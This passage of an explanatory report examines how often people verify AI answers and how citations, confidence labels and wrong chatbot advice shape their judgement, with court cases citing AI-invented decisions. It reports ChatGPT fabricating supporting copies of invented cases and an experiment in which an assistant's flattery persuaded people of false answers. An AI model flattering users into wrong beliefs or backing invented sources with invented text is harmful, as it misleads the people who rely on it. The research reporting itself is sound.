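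Formal proofs remove the problem of untested cases. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The check works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof, and whether or not any earlier text contains the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how the proof came with a version in Lean. No reference could have confirmed the answer beforehand, because nobody knew whether the conjecture was true.

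Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that this statement is the one intended. Small details can change its meaning. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may write a formula that means something different from the same formula in a textbook.

A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every prime number divisible by four is greater than a trillion" is true because no prime number is divisible by four. If a theorem's conditions accidentally contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Mathematicians therefore need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

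Proving a result doesn't show whether it matters in practice. In November 2026, Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers, with proofs checked in Lean. One result was a new attack on certain lattice problems, but the proofs didn't determine whether it threatened the encryption standards that the US government has adopted. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break those standards. The panel also expected the attack to improve, which Lean can't check.

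## How often people check AI answers

How often people consult a source to check an AI answer is *b* in the formula for errors that get through. It is hard to measure because most checking leaves no record. In surveys, most people say they check AI answers at least some of the time. But when researchers record what people do, they mostly find that people look at the sources for about one answer in ten or fewer.

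### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults about whether, why and how they check what generative AI gives them. People replied in their own words, and 890 gave a relevant answer. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

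About 25% said they compared the results with other sources, such as search engines, other websites or the pages the AI cited. The true share may be higher, since nobody prompted them with a list of methods. A few people compared several AI tools or asked an expert. Common reasons people gave for not checking were that they used AI only for unimportant things, that they trusted it, or that checking would waste the time AI had saved them.

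About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people could miss the errors that are hardest to spot. The wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum is one such error.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found even more reported checking among 1,000 American adults who use an AI chatbot at least once a month. In their survey, also from May 2025, 94.7% said they verify responses some of the time, 3.9% said they never do, and 1.4% said they always do.

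The gap between 13% and 1.4% for "always" probably comes largely from differences in the questions. One person Kelley's team surveyed wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", which isn't the same as checking every answer. Warren's team asked how often people took each of seven steps, from looking for more information online to discussing the topic with a friend. This gives people more ways to count as having checked, but makes "always" harder to claim.

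Warren's team also asked what motivates people to double-check. The most common reasons were to make sure the information was accurate for their own use (58.5%) and before sharing it (52.2%). Only 38.9% chose important or high-stakes subject matter. That figure may understate how many people check because the stakes are high. People could pick several reasons, but someone checking a medicine's dose might have picked only accuracy for their own use.

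Neither survey measures *b*, because the surveys count people who check and *b* depends on how many answers those people check. If 75% of people check one answer in ten and the rest check none, then 75% check "at least sometimes", but 92.5% of answers go unchecked. People may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible.

### Looking at the citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate how much they trusted each reply. For 197 participants, each reply had one or five numbered citations, and hovering over a number showed the web address. Of these, 42.1% checked a citation at least once, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%). If the three-quarters of people who check in Kelley's survey are equally selective, they check about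 17% of all the answers that respondents receive.

That estimate is very rough. The experiment took place in March 2024, and nothing depended on whether the answers were right, so people had little reason to look. On the other hand, a glance at a web address is a weak check. People may be able to tell from the address that a citation is irrelevant, but they can't confirm that the page contains the claim.

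People don't open many sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates asked nine chatbots questions and judged whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). The students were still satisfied with most systems, usually rating them above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and some may have already known the answer to one of the questions, why leaves change colour in autumn.

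### Clicks from Google's AI Overviews

Browsing records show what people do when they haven't been given a task. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used records from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center monitor their web browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
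|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be too low. The Pew team counted a click when the next page a person visited matched one of the first three links in the Overview, so it would miss a click on a fourth link. It also collected the Overviews on 10 and 11 April, between ten days and six weeks after the searches. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews for the same query on different days almost never cite exactly the same pages, so some people may have clicked a source that was no longer listed when the team collected the Overview.

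Even so, people probably seldom checked an answer immediately by clicking a link. Ordinary search results can also serve as a check, but including all clicks on them raises the total to only about 9% of visits. The records can't show whether somebody already knew the answer, or looked it up later in a book or on another device. A new Google search to check the answer would count as continuing to search, not as a click on a source.

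The data are also observational, so they don't establish that Overviews cause people to click less. Google may show Overviews more often for questions that people can answer at a glance. The differences remained when the Pew team controlled for the query's length and form and for individual habits, but those controls don't fully capture what a person wanted to know.

In a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tracked the searches of 1,065 American Chrome users for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension removed the Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a drop of 38%. On searches that don't produce one, the two groups clicked about equally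 often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and report that links inside the Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an Overview, people clicked a cited source roughly three times per 100 such searches. That exceeds Pew's 1%, but Agarwal and Sen counted every click, while Pew counted only the next page visited.

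The 38% drop in clicks in the experiment means that people see fewer of the original pages, where they might have noticed an error or a second opinion. It doesn't measure how much less they check answers, because without an Overview people often click to find an answer rather than to check one. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, so people didn't seem to miss those pages.

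### Checks that people write down or type

Diaries can record checks that don't involve a click. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned people to learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search without AI Overviews. The ChatGPT group described checking something against another source in 3 of 98 diary entries (3%), compared with 27 of 140 (19%) for the Google group. In another three entries, ChatGPT users said they meant to verify something but didn't describe doing it.

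Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study. Mittal and colleagues also warn against treating the counts of checks as measurements, because people may check without mentioning it in a diary. The difference between the groups is still large enough to suggest that ChatGPT users check less. Somebody using Google sees a page of competing sources and can easily compare two of them, while somebody using ChatGPT has to decide to look elsewhere.

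People can also check facts by challenging the chatbot itself. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an automated tool to look for this and other habits in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all of which went beyond a single question and answer. When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the chat and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. But they put more effort into their instructions and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

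A polished document may look finished, so people may see no need to check it. Anthropic also suggests that these tasks may depend less on facts, or that people may check the results elsewhere. The last explanation is especially plausible for programs, because running a program is often a better check than asking Claude about it, and may leave no trace in the conversation.

None of these studies gives a value of *b* that applies to AI use in general. Browsing records miss people who check without clicking, and they wrongly include people who click out of curiosity. But *b* could be near 75% only if the studies missed nearly all checking. For everyday questions, 10% or 20% seems more likely.

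### When skipping a check makes sense

A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *C* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

In Oumi's test, about 9% of AI Overviews gave a wrong answer. If a check catches 70% of errors and takes three minutes of someone's time, worth $1, it is worthwhile only when believing a wrong answer would cost more than $1 / (0.09 × 0.70), or about $16. Few people would lose $16 by believing that Marley's museum opened in 1987, so most readers can reasonably leave that date unchecked.

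The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Case | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Cost of the check | Check if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 9% | 70% | $1 | $16 |
| Obscure subject | 30% | 70% | $1 | $5 |
| Very reliable tool | 1% | 70% | $1 | $143 |
| Poor source to check against | 9% | 20% | $1 | $56 |
| Long report to read | 9% | 70% | $10 | $159 |

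The rule leaves out the harm from wrongly rejecting a correct answer, which would raise all of these thresholds. It also assumes that users know the chance of error, which they can misjudge from experience. Suppose someone gets 100 answers, 9 of them wrong, and checks 10 at random. On average they catch 0.63 errors. If they treat every unchecked answer as correct, they will conclude that the tool is wrong about 0.6% of the time. Their threshold then rises from $16 to about $227, so they check less and see fewer errors.

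The same person would get a much better estimate by counting only the answers they checked. Finding 0.63 errors in 10 checks suggests an error rate of about 6%, and a threshold of $23. This estimate is still a little low because checks miss some errors, and ten checks are far too few to rely on. But it doesn't fall just because the person checks less. Some people in Kelley's survey said they had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the AI. That is reasonable if their checks kept confirming the answers, but not if they mostly hadn't noticed any errors.

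The rule can also give the wrong result when one person pays for the check and others bear the loss. Suppose a travel website copies the wrong opening year and the mistake costs each of 1,000 readers 5 cents. No single reader should spend $1 to check the year, but together they lose $50, well above the $16 threshold. The website should therefore check the year before publishing it, even if the error would cost the website almost nothing.

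### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed court documents that cite cases an AI tool invented. This has happened even though a false citation can be expensive and court filings should be among the easiest documents to check, since a lawyer can look up a cited decision in an official record.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the cases when the court and the other side challenged them. They submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. A tool that invents a case can also invent its text, so the copies weren't outside evidence that the cases existed.

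The cost rule strongly favours a check here. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes one minute to look up a case, the lookup costs $5, and it will reveal nearly every invented case. If relying on an invented case could lose $5,000, the lookup is worthwhile when the chance that the case is invented exceeds about one in a thousand. Counting the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would make it worthwhile at even lower odds.

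*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that finds the case a citation refers to. A version for developers checks all the citations in a document against a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had counted 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. His database covers many countries and also includes filings that misquote or misrepresent real cases. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

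These numbers don't show what share of lawyers check their citations. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that this leaves out anyone who wasn't caught, or whose court didn't report it. There is also no count of filings that used AI and got every citation right. Charlotin told Robert that the number of cases isn't especially large, all things considered.

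The number is also falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, which would reach about 200 by the end of the year at the same pace, although he may still find older cases. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts because AI makes up fewer of them (a lower *p*), and lawyers may be checking no more often than before.

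In 2023, the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then took in its full text and added links to the citations in it, which led to more invented cases. According to the UNC Law Library's account, both soon removed the text and added warnings. For a few days, though, anyone who searched for the case could have found what looked like confirmation.

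As with research papers, a lookup shows only that a case exists, and a lawyer has to read it to see whether it supports the point. Half an hour of reading costs $150 at the same hourly rate. With a 70% chance of catching a misuse and the same $5,000 loss, reading the case is worthwhile only if the chance of a misuse is above 4%, far higher than the threshold for a lookup. A court might also have overturned the decision since, which lawyers usually check with a paid service. Hicks cites a test of AI-written legal briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, which a lookup would still find because they exist.

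### Rules that require a check

Some courts now explicitly require checking. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) require anyone who signs a filing to state that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026. In a related order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) explains that it wanted one statewide approach instead of different local requirements. The order also says that courts may impose penalties for filings that break the rule.

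Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that come from generative AI. Those who don't could lose their case. In November, the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted a rule that a human must review every filing that uses AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented.

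Penalties of this kind raise *L* for the person who decides whether to check, which should help when a client or an opponent would otherwise bear the loss. They help less if that person thinks there is almost no chance of an error, because someone who believes that AI never invents cases has no reason to fear a penalty for citing an invented one. A rule that names the exact check, as Florida's does, may work better for such people because they have to confirm that each case exists whether or not they doubt it.

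It is too early to tell how much these rules change behaviour. Charlotin's count was already falling before Florida's rule took effect, and it covers courts around the world, so most of the decline must have other causes. A better test would compare filings in the same court before and after a rule, including filings that nobody had challenged.

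## How citations, checks and warnings change people's judgement

Courts can require lawyers to check AI output, but most people decide for themselves whether to trust it, using whatever help the product offers, such as a link, an explanation, a confidence label or a warning in small print. Researchers have tested all of these, but many of the experiments measure how much people trust an answer rather than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

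Suppose people accept 80% of an AI tool's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and adding links raises these shares to 90% and 70%. People now trust the tool more, but the gap between the two shares, known as discernment, is still 20 points. An aid that helps people check answers should widen this gap. If 90 of every 100 answers are right, people judge 84 correctly instead of 76, but only because they accept more answers of both kinds. They also accept seven wrong answers instead of six, so over-reliance has increased.

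### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults the text of nine Google AI answers on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the plain text, and the others saw the same text with an addition or a different label. People rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table compares each group with the one that saw the plain AI answer.

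| What people saw | Change in trust | Change in time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
| Colours marking how certain each statement is | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | −1.7 seconds |
| An introduction to AI search, with pros and cons | −0.01 | −1.3 seconds |
| The text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | −2.5 seconds |

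Only the links and the colours clearly changed trust. The small rise for ordinary search results disappeared in a stricter test.

For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. A broken link looks like a working one until somebody opens it, and adding links led to only about one extra click of any kind for every three answers. Replacing just one link per answer was also a mild test.

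Participants in this experiment didn't have to judge whether answers were right, so the results can't show in general whether the extra trust was a mistake. It probably was for Google's answer on how governments fight inflation. That answer included cutting taxes and raising public spending, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links still raised trust in the answer, even though the cited article's title could have alerted readers to the error.

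In the experiment that recorded how often people hovered over citations, Ding and colleagues also tested citations that had nothing to do with the answer. The 303 participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one or five relevant ones, and others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and by 0.27 points compared with random ones.

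Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they didn't test this difference separately, and it could be due to chance. Their analysis also treats ten ratings by the same person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is stronger than the evidence that random ones do.

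People who hovered over a citation to see its address tended to trust the answer less. When the citation they checked was random, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. Because participants chose which citations to check, these results can't establish whether checking lowered their trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations and removed the trust they had gained, but people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it, and a strange-sounding answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking. To find out what checking does, researchers would have to pick answers at random and ask people to check those.

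People's trust in later answers didn't fall after they checked a random citation either. They may not have recognised the address as irrelevant, or may have blamed that one citation rather than the chatbot.

### Searching, fact-checks and explanations

Media literacy courses often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments testing this advice, which found that searching can make people more likely to believe false news. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Someone who looked up the hot-dog championship Thomas Germain invented would have had the same problem, because the page most likely to mention it was his own.

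However, people weren't randomly assigned good or poor search results. Those who search using a false headline's wording may get worse pages and may also be more inclined to believe the headline. Poor results may plausibly cause the effect, but comparing people who got good and poor results doesn't prove it.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to see political headlines with or without fact-checks written by AI. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

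The model caught 90% of false headlines, but it handled true ones badly, and its errors offset the benefit of its correct labels. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it marked them as uncertain, perhaps because they had expected a clear rejection. The model is now several generations old. A better one would mislabel fewer headlines, but people would probably still follow its wrong labels.

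People who chose to see the AI checks were more likely to believe false headlines. This result has the same weakness as the one on checking citations, because people who open a fact-check may differ from those who don't.

Explanations can also mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true, using either search results or a language model's explanation of its verdict. People who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate on average, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people both the explanation and the search results made them no more accurate than showing the search results alone. They could have checked the explanations against the search results, but evidently they didn't do so often enough to improve their accuracy.

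*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, as a checking aid should. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but a model can give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer, such as 1987 for the opening of Bob Marley's museum.

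The benefit of sources is compatible with Li and Aral's finding that people trusted broken links as much as working ones. A link can raise trust just by being there, but it can improve accuracy only if people open it and the page helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. According to the paper on appropriate reliance, junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. Warren and colleagues report that the people in that experiment who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

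### Following a wrong answer

Experiments that randomize whether the AI is right give the clearest evidence that good help improves judgement and bad help harms it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

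In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot as often as they liked. For each puzzle, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Although about half the advice was wrong, chatbot users were more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% compared with 65%).

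Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happens, because the wrong advice matched the mistake people tend to make anyway. Somebody who already thought the ball cost 10 cents would count as following the chatbot. The drop in accuracy is better evidence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those where people didn't consult the chatbot. If access made no difference on those, the drop was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) where people did consult it. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points from consulting it when it was right.

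Accepting advice too readily can still pay off. If the chatbot is right on a share *g* of puzzles, and people treat its advice as they did in the experiment, those with access will solve an average share of

0.710 × *g* + 0.315 × (1 − *g*).

This exceeds the 45.8% that people solved alone, provided *g* is above about 36%. Today's leading models are right far more often than that on most factual questions, so uncritical users will probably do better with them than without help. They will do worse on the questions the model gets wrong, and they won't know which ones those are.

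People who reject wrong advice don't always find the right answer. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time and got the right answer 20% of the time. In the other 7%, they rejected the advice but gave a different wrong answer.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn rewards for accuracy.

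### Paying people and telling them the answer

Shaw and Nave's third study had 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
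| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People rejected more wrong advice and less right advice, so they became more discerning, not just more suspicious. Some of the improvement came from thinking harder about the puzzles, since their accuracy without the chatbot rose even more. They still followed most of the wrong advice. A bad chatbot could also hurt their results more, because they solved more puzzles on their own. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot would need to be right at least 53% of the time to help them, compared with 31% for the group without pay or feedback.

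The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think feedback matters. In its experiments, people answered 30 difficult two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much that record had affected people's trust.

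When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. So people used an assistant's record when they were shown it, but couldn't work it out from the conversations. The questions were hard, and students in an earlier trial had got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so people often knew little that would help them judge the arguments.

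Feedback has a drawback too. People learn how reliable the assistant has been, which is a sound reason to trust it somewhat more, but they don't learn whether its current answer is correct. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an assistant that had been right four times could persuade people of a false answer to the fifth question. One student gave up a correct answer this way.

The assistant was also considerably more persuasive in conversation than when it only stated its answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. Asking a chatbot a follow-up question can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, even if the user is trying to check that answer.

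Outside the laboratory, people rarely get feedback on a chatbot's answers. A programmer finds out quickly whether a program runs, but someone who reads that Marley's museum opened in 1987 may never learn that the date is wrong. They would have to check an outside source, and people do that for only a small share of answers.

### Confidence labels and highlighting

A chatbot can instead show how likely it is to be right. Warren and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most people also saw a label showing high or low confidence, a percentage, icons for sources, or a combination of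 these.

People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Ratings were also 0.15 points higher with a high-confidence signal than with a low-confidence one, about the same as the gap between right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned these signals regardless of whether the answer was right, and found no sign that their effect differed between right and wrong answers. If that holds generally, signals that were always correct would double the gap to about 0.3 points, signals unrelated to the truth would leave it unchanged, and misleading ones would shrink it.

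Even the most effective indicator made only a small difference on a five-point scale. The source icons made no clear difference to perceived accuracy, but participants saw them in a screenshot and couldn't click on them. Participants also made no decisions based on the answer, so the experiment measured their impressions, not the quality of their choices. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of indicator no longer affected it.

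Labels are also easy to misunderstand. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For that person, a high-confidence label would reduce *b*, the chance that somebody checks an error.

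Highlighting can rate individual statements instead of the whole answer. Li and Aral marked statements with valid references in green, and statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the average drop came from the orange-only answers. Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but they never tested green alone, so their results don't show that marking well-supported statements lowers trust.

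The lower trust may have been reasonable, because the orange highlighting marked statements that really were in dispute. But people also spent about five seconds (10%) less than usual on each highlighted answer. They may have treated the colours as a verdict rather than a reason to look more closely.

Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can change what people accept as well as what they trust. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. This problem grows as AI improves. If 9 of 100 answers are wrong, and highlighting makes people reject an extra 20% of the wrong answers and an extra 5% of the correct ones, they avoid about 2 more errors but reject about 5 more correct answers. That is worthwhile for drug doses, where rejecting a correct answer may only mean asking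 a pharmacist, but probably not for plant care.

### General warnings and prompts to check one claim

A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't by itself help people tell them apart. It could still help by making people check more. Among the experiments here, the closest thing to such a warning is an introduction shown to participants in Li and Aral's study, which mentioned misrepresented facts and bias among the limitations of AI search. On average, it changed neither people's trust in the answers nor their willingness to share them. People who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

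That introduction was a poor test of a warning because more of it was about the advantages, including the claim that Google's system significantly reduces errors. A plain line such as "AI can make mistakes" might work differently. But people can get used to a message that appears below every answer, and it doesn't identify which claim to check.

A more specific prompt could name the claim that most needs checking. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues suggested that a chatbot put its uncertain statements in bold and ask users to fact-check those. Suppose an answer has ten claims and one is false. A person who checks one claim at random has a 10% chance of choosing the false one. If the chatbot marks one claim and is right about which one is false half the time, checking the marked claim raises that chance to 50% for the same effort.

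People may take the unmarked claims as verified. If the chatbot marks the wrong claim in the other half of cases, someone who would otherwise have noticed the real error might now miss it. A model is also unlikely to mark a mistake that it makes every time.

Warren and colleagues tested a similar prompt. Some low-confidence answers about the snake plant ended with a note that few sources gave the same instructions and advice to double-check with a gardening resource. But the researchers measured only what people thought of the answer, not whether they would look anything up. A better test would give people answers with known errors, mark one claim for a random half of the participants, and compare how many errors each group corrects, how many true claims it removes and how many minutes it spends.
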